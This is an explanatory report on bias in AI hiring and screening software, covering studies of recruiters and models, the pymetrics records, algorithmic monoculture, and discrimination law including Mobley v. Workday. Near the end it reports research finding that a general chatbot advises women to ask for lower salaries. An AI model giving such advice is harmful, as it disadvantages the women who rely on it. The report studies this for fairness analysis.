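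The study did not randomly assign discretion. The researchers also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The study did not test whether exceptions helped or harmed any demographic group, and Hoffman and colleagues use "bias" to mean any preference that conflicts with the company's interests. The result is a good reason to doubt managers' exceptions to a useful test, but it is weak evidence about exceptions to a discriminatory one.

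Recruiters can also be less favourable to women and minorities than the software they review. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assess the same interviews with real applicants for US technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' assessments, and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

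The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting success in the job market a year later. But most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so its scores may partly predict whom other employers select rather than how well those people work.

Advice from such a tool can improve human judgement. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but that the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. Encouraging recruiters to ignore those scores might bring the gap back.

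### What a reviewer would need to correct bias

Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 38% of equally qualified women, an impact ratio of 0.76. A recruiter who reviews ten applicants of each sex would see, on average, five recommended men and about four recommended women, which would not look unusual. At these rates, the gap would become statistically significant only with about 130 applicants in each group. A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time, or shares the work with colleagues, is unlikely to notice the gap.

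A recruiter who knows about the gap still does not know which decisions to change. The model rejects 62 of every 100 women, and about 12 of those 62 would need to be accepted to match the men's rate. Reversing a fifth of all the model's decisions at random would shrink the gap from 12 points to about seven, but many of the reversals would be mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out the more basic difficulty that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

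Reviewers therefore need to see rejected applications as well as the shortlist, and have enough time to assess them. They could also record their own rating before they see the model's, so that the recommendation cannot influence it, but none of the experiments described here tested that order. For a doubtful case, software can rerun the model on the same application with a different name, which may reveal an effect of the name that the model's written explanation leaves out.

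In follow-up interviews, professionals from Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment said they seldom learned how their own decisions or the AI's had turned out. They also said they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

Someone also has to compare the totals by group, and it may need to be someone other than the recruiter. Jobindex's recruiters could not see candidates' gender, so Kaya and Bogers used candidates' own statements and guesses from first names to calculate their ratios. The totals should include both the model's recommendations and the recruiters' changes. If recruiters in the example reinstated 10% of the rejected men and 5% of the rejected women, the gap would grow from 12 points to about 14, even if each decision looked reasonable on its own.

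## Records of decisions made by deployed hiring software

Comparing totals by group requires records of real decisions, which companies that sell hiring software seldom share. pymetrics is an exception, and Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. During that period, the software used conventional machine learning, not a language model, to score how applicants played online games. The study therefore shows what can happen when many employers use one vendor's software, but not how language models treat applicants.

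Each applicant played 12 or 16 short games, and pymetrics reused the results for any other application they made in the next 330 days. A model turned the results into a score from 0 to 1, and the software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues had no record of what employers did next, so they treated a missing recommendation as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

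### Pooled and per-position results

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 / 0.583, or 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's data in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

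The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested the size and statistical significance of the gap in each position separately, correcting for the large number of tests.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
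| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most recommended one | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the same test flagged hardly any positions for white or Hispanic applicants. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. (A summary by the researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. It is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.)

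A simple example shows how pooling can hide these gaps. Suppose two groups each send 100 applicants to each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 | 70 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, but the gaps cancel out when the two jobs are combined. Group A's advantage in job 2 does not help a group A applicant who wants job 1.

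Averaging across positions in the pymetrics data probably hid adverse impact more by mixing the affected positions with many unaffected ones than by letting opposite gaps offset each other. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. In the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, the software recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often than the most recommended group. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, that shortfall comes to only about seven points. Grouping positions by type of occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

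Pooling records across jobs can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose the employer for job 1 selects 80% of applicants from each group, and the employer for job 2 selects 20%. If group A sends 150 people to job 1 and 50 to job 2, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B. The ratio is 0.54, even though each employer selects both groups at the same rate.

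### Missing data and possible causes

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing entries, and they could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They expect the true number of affected positions and applications to be higher. The percentages could be too high or too low, since employers that allowed the question may differ from those that did not.

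The applicants also came from many countries. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London. The results therefore apply a US standard to worldwide hiring and are not a count of violations of US law.

The models were not given applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana says she suspects that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race. One game measured risk-taking by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may approach risk differently from someone who has always had enough money. Pymetrics also trained the models on data from each employer's current staff, who may not have been very diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

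### Rejection from every position

Most people in the records (84%) applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to four, the software rejected 10% for all four. Of the 522 who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten, or only about 21 people.

Some applicants would have this experience even if the decisions were unrelated. If position *j* recommends a share *s*_*j* of its applicants, independent decisions would reject someone from all *k* positions with probability

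(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*_*k*).

If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected everywhere, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rate for each position and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independence predicts. This probably happened because similar models repeatedly assessed the same game results. Forty-two models were each used by more than one employer, but few applicants were assessed by the same model twice.

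For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers used a mixture of screening methods. Total rejection was about as common there as independent decisions would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of total rejections at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

That comparison is of limited use because the field experiment used fictitious applications that the researchers had made about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for employers to agree on. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, and employers deciding independently would still reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot tell how much of the excess comes from shared software and how much from reasonable agreement about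 who suits the job.

They also tested whether applying more widely would have helped applicants. Because the software always gives the same score to the same game results, they could ask pymetrics to run past applicants' results through models for jobs those applicants had never applied for. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone got at least 52 recommendations.

However, people do not apply for every job, so the researchers drew random models from those that had assessed people with overlapping applications, as a rough guide to the jobs each person might want. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets the applicant considered by a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

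### Whether sharing an algorithm puts more people out of work

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same algorithm or similar ones. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the pymetrics study, objects that this can shut the same people out everywhere. She argues that those people could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative, such as adding some randomness to screening, would reduce the exclusion.

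In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that screening software does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not employers share an algorithm. They add that rejection by one employer does not imply rejection by the next, because the first employer's hires leave the pool and the runner-up moves to the top. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who still isn't hired, though they accept that an interview provides some practice.

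Employers that use different algorithms can also leave the same person without work year after year. Suppose two employers each have one job to fill. One ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C are hired. If both rankings reverse the following year, A and C are hired again and B still has no job. If both employers had started with the ranking A, B, C, then C would have no job in the first year and A would have none after the reversal.

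The point about the number of jobs is correct, but it barely addresses who goes without one and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan answer that concern by relying on algorithms that respond when people gain experience or credentials. They regard a system that fixes someone's score regardless of effort as a caricature. Pymetrics came close to such a system because applicants could not replay its games for 330 days, and a poor result carried over to other employers during that time.

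Hedden and Raghavan's argument about groups also depends on what is known about the algorithms. If nothing is known, a shared algorithm is no more likely than several different ones to leave an entire group jobless. But the largest gaps in the pymetrics models are now known to have mostly disadvantaged the same two groups. Neither group was close to being excluded entirely, so this is a reason to correct the models but doesn't prove that employers should use different vendors. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one shared algorithm than in many separate ones.

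They take two other objections more seriously. One is that several algorithms together contain more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers with separate algorithms hired better candidates than employers that shared a single algorithm of equal accuracy. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but building one may be impractical. The other is that if an algorithm always favours the candidates who currently look best, its underrating of someone else may never come to light. With separate algorithms, that person is more likely to get a chance somewhere.

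### How much language models agree

Employers that use different language models may still reject the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared some of these ratings with the researchers' own. The models tended to make the same errors, even across companies, and the more accurate models shared more errors.

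Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the models' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all the employers used the same model, it would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter of applicants. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

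A second simulation limited the number of jobs, with 60 applicants and 30 employers that could each hire one person. The results partly support Hedden and Raghavan:

- Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model, because the top-ranked people could choose among many offers.
- Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but raised it about sevenfold when employers ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.
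- Employers hired the best-rated applicants least often when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company, so accuracy mattered more to them than variety.

Agreement between models can also result from better judgement. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training increased the share of candidates who were usually rejected by at least nine of ten models, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the additional agreement was unrelated to demographic cues and probably reflected qualifications, to which the post-trained models responded more strongly. But the share after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, gender and age. Qualifications cannot explain that range, because every profile appeared in all eight versions.

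### Eightfold's comparison with real hiring outcomes

None of these simulations includes data on who was actually hired. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses such data for about 10,000 candidate–job pairs from 2023 and 2024. It compares nine language models with Match Score, a conventional model trained on hiring records. Match Score was more accurate and did better on racial fairness. Eightfold, which employs all four authors, makes Match Score, and the data came from the company's own bias audit.

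Every model received the same résumés with names and contact details removed. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. The accuracy measure, ROC AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the impact ratios, candidates counted as selected if they scored at or above the model's median score.

| | Match Score | Language models, worst to best |
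|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (ROC AUC) | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio by gender | 0.933 | 0.850 to 0.997 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.640 to 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and gender together | 0.906 | 0.603 to 0.773 |

Match Score's advantage in accuracy is unsurprising, since it was trained on hiring decisions and the language models were given only a prompt. The advantage may also be inflated, because the outcome labels record employers' decisions, and Match Score may have influenced those decisions if recruiters could see its scores. The study does not report whether they could.

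The fairness results are harder to interpret. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the language models' low ratios to inherent bias, but they did not swap identities on matched résumés, and they pooled all positions. With pooled positions, groups that apply for different jobs can have different selection rates even if a model treats them identically within each job. The study also does not report how often each group succeeded, so readers cannot tell whether the language models' selection rates or Match Score's nearly equal ones were closer to actual outcomes.

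The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about who is affected. GPT-4o's racial ratio of 0.774 is its selection rate for Native American candidates (59.3%) divided by its rate for Asian candidates (76.6%). It selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.96. In the pymetrics records, by contrast, Asian applicants were among the groups that did worst, so an employer cannot infer from one system which group another will disadvantage.

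The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also no longer current. The comparison is a good reason to check a general language model's selection rates before using it to screen applicants, but it is poor evidence that Match Score is fairer.

Employers can collect better evidence than either study had. Bana recommends advancing a random sample of applicants regardless of their software scores and tracking how they perform. If those the software would have rejected perform as well as those it recommended, the software is turning away good candidates. With a large enough sample, the employer could also check whether it does so more often for one group than another.

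## What discrimination law requires, and what cases and official audits have shown

An employer that tracks a random sample of applicants learns whether its screening scores predict performance. In the United States, it may need that evidence in court, because an employer whose screen rejects one group much more often than another has to show that the screen relates to the job. The law also limits how the employer may reduce the difference in rejection rates, and some remedies that researchers have tested may be unlawful in hiring.

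### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs, even without intent, when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it.

In a case against the software company Workday, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) lists what an applicant has to prove. For disparate impact, the applicant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused the disparity. For disparate treatment, the applicant must have been qualified and the circumstances must suggest intent. An employer's knowledge that a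 policy would hurt a group is not enough to show intent.

An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less disparate impact. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

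US law therefore does not require equal selection rates, and a low impact ratio alone does not settle a case. Disparate treatment is closer to the counterfactual fairness test, but it requires intent, and a failed name-swap test shows only that the name changed the output. Courts have not yet decided when a model's response to a name counts as its user's intent.

Discrimination law protects every group. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. If a screening tool rejects a man because it favours women, he has the same kind of claim as a woman would in the reverse case. This matters because many recent models slightly favour women.

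### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1991 Congress added another rule to Title VII. When selecting applicants, an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end the practice of reporting test results as percentiles within each racial group.

The rule can expose a developer to liability for removing a disparity as well as for leaving it in place. The screener that selected 56 applicants from group A and 38 from group B is an example. If the groups are racial, leaving the screener unchanged invites a disparate-impact claim. Lowering the cut-off for group B until 56 of its members pass would remove the disparity, but the 1991 rule forbids this.

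The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a disparate-impact suit. But the Court also said that an employer may consider how a test will affect different groups while designing it.

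A developer's legal risk therefore depends on when and how a remedy is applied. Deleting names and moving each activation to the same midpoint both apply one rule to everyone. Training on copies with the identity swapped uses group membership only while the model is being built. Separate cut-offs and re-ranking towards a target share are much riskier, because they move particular applicants up or down based on their group. Courts have not settled whether a language model's résumé score is an "employment-related test" or whether the ban covers a recruiter's search results, where the people listed may not have applied for anything.

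A developer could also train several models, keep those that predict performance about equally well, and release the one with the smallest gap between groups. This fits the legal emphasis on less discriminatory alternatives, and the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. Critics can object that choosing a model for its racial results is a decision based on race. *Ricci* offers good support for the choice if the developer makes it before anyone has applied, but weaker support if the employer switches models after seeing who passed.

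The ban does not mention age or disability, so an employer may adjust a disabled applicant's assessment as an accommodation, which the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) sometimes requires.

### What Executive Order 14281 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to reassess investigations and lawsuits that relied on it. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025.

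The order changed enforcement but left Title VII as it was. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it. Applicants can still sue after the EEOC closes a charge. States can also enforce their own laws, although the order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them. Disparate treatment remains a federal enforcement priority.

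Private suits over hiring software are a poor substitute for agency investigations, because an agency can demand an employer's selection rates, while an applicant sees only their own rejection. There has been little litigation over this software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Experts told Reuters that many applicants do not know when an employer has used it.

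### Whether a software vendor can be liable

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main exception. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and got none. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has decided whether they do. The rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead, and at that stage the judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

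Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him, arguing that Workday was an "employment agency", as Workforce Bulletin reports. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument because Mobley had not alleged that Workday finds candidates for employers. The court let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers, since federal law counts an employer's agent as an employer. Mobley had plausibly alleged that those customers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's software.

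Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its program takes no part in the decision. She also asked Workday about a vendor that sells a tool secretly designed to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

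She dismissed the claims that Workday itself discriminated intentionally, because the complaint contained no facts to show it, but she let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Mobley's supporting facts included a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

A rejection at that hour suggests automation but does not show discrimination. The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which they attribute to a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. Someone with a 7.6% chance of an offer on each application would have about a 0.04% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. With a 3% chance of an offer, which may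 be realistic for competitive jobs, that rises to about 5%, and many thousands of people apply that often. Lin held only that the pattern made the claim plausible.

### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The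 order did not decide which labels mean that an applicant was not recommended.

Workday objected that the effects of a second tool, Workday Assessment Connector, would vary with the make-up of each employer's existing workforce. Lin answered that statistics can prove the net effect of a single policy even if some units show no disparity. That answer is legally sound at this stage, but the statistical proof is the hard part of the case, because pooling jobs can hide gaps in individual positions, as it did in the pymetrics records, or create a gap that no employer caused.

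Several disputes followed in the next year:

- In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.
- In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age, as Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains. By late April the two sides were arguing over whether an appeals court should review the question at once, according to Mealey's' *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).
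- In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

The last ruling means the plaintiffs have to compile their own statistics. It may also encourage other vendors to run their bias tests through lawyers, which would keep more results from applicants and researchers.

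On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed even for people who live outside California. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. Many other AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

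Lin also allowed a claim under the ADA to proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software screened her out through signs of medical leave and treatment, HR Dive reports. Her claim brings the problem of unexplained employment gaps into court. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it had merit.

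In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue as a class for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

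The missing ages are a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case, though graduation years could stand in for them. The comparison of employers is less persuasive. Most applications fail with or without AI, so both groups of employers would reject many applicants even if the software lowered older applicants' chances. The relevant measure is the rejection rate. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

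### Whether the disputed tools are language models

The November filings name three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which grades how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which HiredScore says looks for suitable people among those who applied for other jobs. Workday says two companies built the features and trained them on different data. The court's orders describe machine learning and the extraction of skills from text, which either a language model or older software could do.

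In a release note for August 5, 2026, Workday (2026) announced that a large language model would replace Spotlight's earlier method of matching basic qualifications and assigning the final grade. The model checks each qualification separately against the résumé and gives the recruiter an explanation of the result. The change came more than three years after Mobley sued, so most of the disputed decisions predate it. The case may establish who is liable for screening software, but it is unlikely to produce much evidence about how language models treat applicants.

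Such checks are not always reliable, as Roy and colleagues' experiment showed. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes an outside firm's bias analysis, which used applications to Workday itself. Other employers configure the feature for different jobs and attract different applicants, so they cannot assume that the results apply to them.

### New York City's Local Law 144

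Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two together. For a tool that gives scores, a candidate counts as selected if they score above the sample median. This lets an auditor work without knowing the employer's cut-off, but it can miss the disparity that applicants face. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of them above the median, and eight of the ten highest scorers come from group A. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1, but if the employer interviews only the top ten,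 the ratio is 0.25.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. It does not require audits to cover age or disability. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, which brings back the pooling problem.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 review of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and that the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

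Two complaints are therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law. Candidates can complain about a missing notice only if they know that a tool assessed them, which is what the notice was supposed to tell them. Employers can also decide for themselves that their tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision, and so publish nothing.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and selection as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers must manage risks, examine their training and test data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell candidates that it is being used.

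These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027, in a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. Until then, Europe's existing equality and data-protection laws apply.

The act requires providers to check for bias but does not specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. A provider could use a name-swap test, compare error rates or compare selection rates, and the same screener can pass one of these tests and fail another. Technical standards may narrow the choice.

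An employer that uses a general chatbot to screen applicants may count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting résumés to a common format, can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people.

### California, Colorado and Connecticut

California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact to hiring software, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Whether and how well an employer tested for bias can count for or against it in a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason to test, but the regulations don't prescribe a metric. Starting in January 2027, separate privacy rules will require notices about automated hiring decisions and, in some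 cases, a way to opt out.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new version, which starts on January 1, 2027, relies on notice, explanations of adverse decisions, and chances to correct data and ask for human review. An applicant may learn why a model rejected her, but finding out whether it would have accepted her under another name still requires testing with matched applications.

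Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It may change little in practice, because employers already could not escape federal liability by delegating hiring, as Lin noted in a 2024 order. But the law does remove any doubt about whether employers can defend themselves by blaming a vendor's model.

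### Job recommendations and chatbot advice

Most of these rules concern employers choosing among applicants. They reach a job seeker's side of the market only in part.

| Rule | Fairness criterion | Job recommendations | General chatbot's career advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No disparate treatment, no unjustified disparate impact | Possibly, if the platform is an employment agency | Probably not |
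| Local Law 144 | None required; impact ratios must be published | No | No |
| EU AI Act | None specified; providers must check for bias | Targeted job advertisements, and probably similar recommenders | Not as a high-risk use |
| California civil-rights rules | Same two bans as federal law, under state law | Yes, where software targets job advertisements for an employer | Probably not |
| Colorado's 2026 law | None; notice, explanation and review | Only if the output materially influences a hiring decision | Probably not |
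| Connecticut's SB 5 | None added by the ban on the AI defence | Only where existing law applies | Only where existing law applies |

Title VII and the ADA define an employment agency as anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or finds job opportunities for workers. Lin held that Workday did not meet this definition, noting that Mobley found the postings himself and that nobody alleged Workday had brought them to his attention. A platform that recommends postings does bring them to job seekers' attention, so it has a weaker argument than Workday had that it is not an employment agency. The definition in the age-discrimination statute covers only finding workers for employers, which makes a claim by an older job seeker harder unless employers pay the platform to fill their jobs.

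All of these laws apply less directly to a general chatbot that tells women to ask for lower salaries, because it neither decides whom to hire nor regularly places people in jobs. The employer who eventually pays less may never know that the user asked a model for advice. A claim would have to rely on other law, such as rules on discrimination in services to the public. The pay gap that Born and colleagues found is one of the better-documented differences in how language models treat men and women, but it is also one of the hardest to address under employment law.
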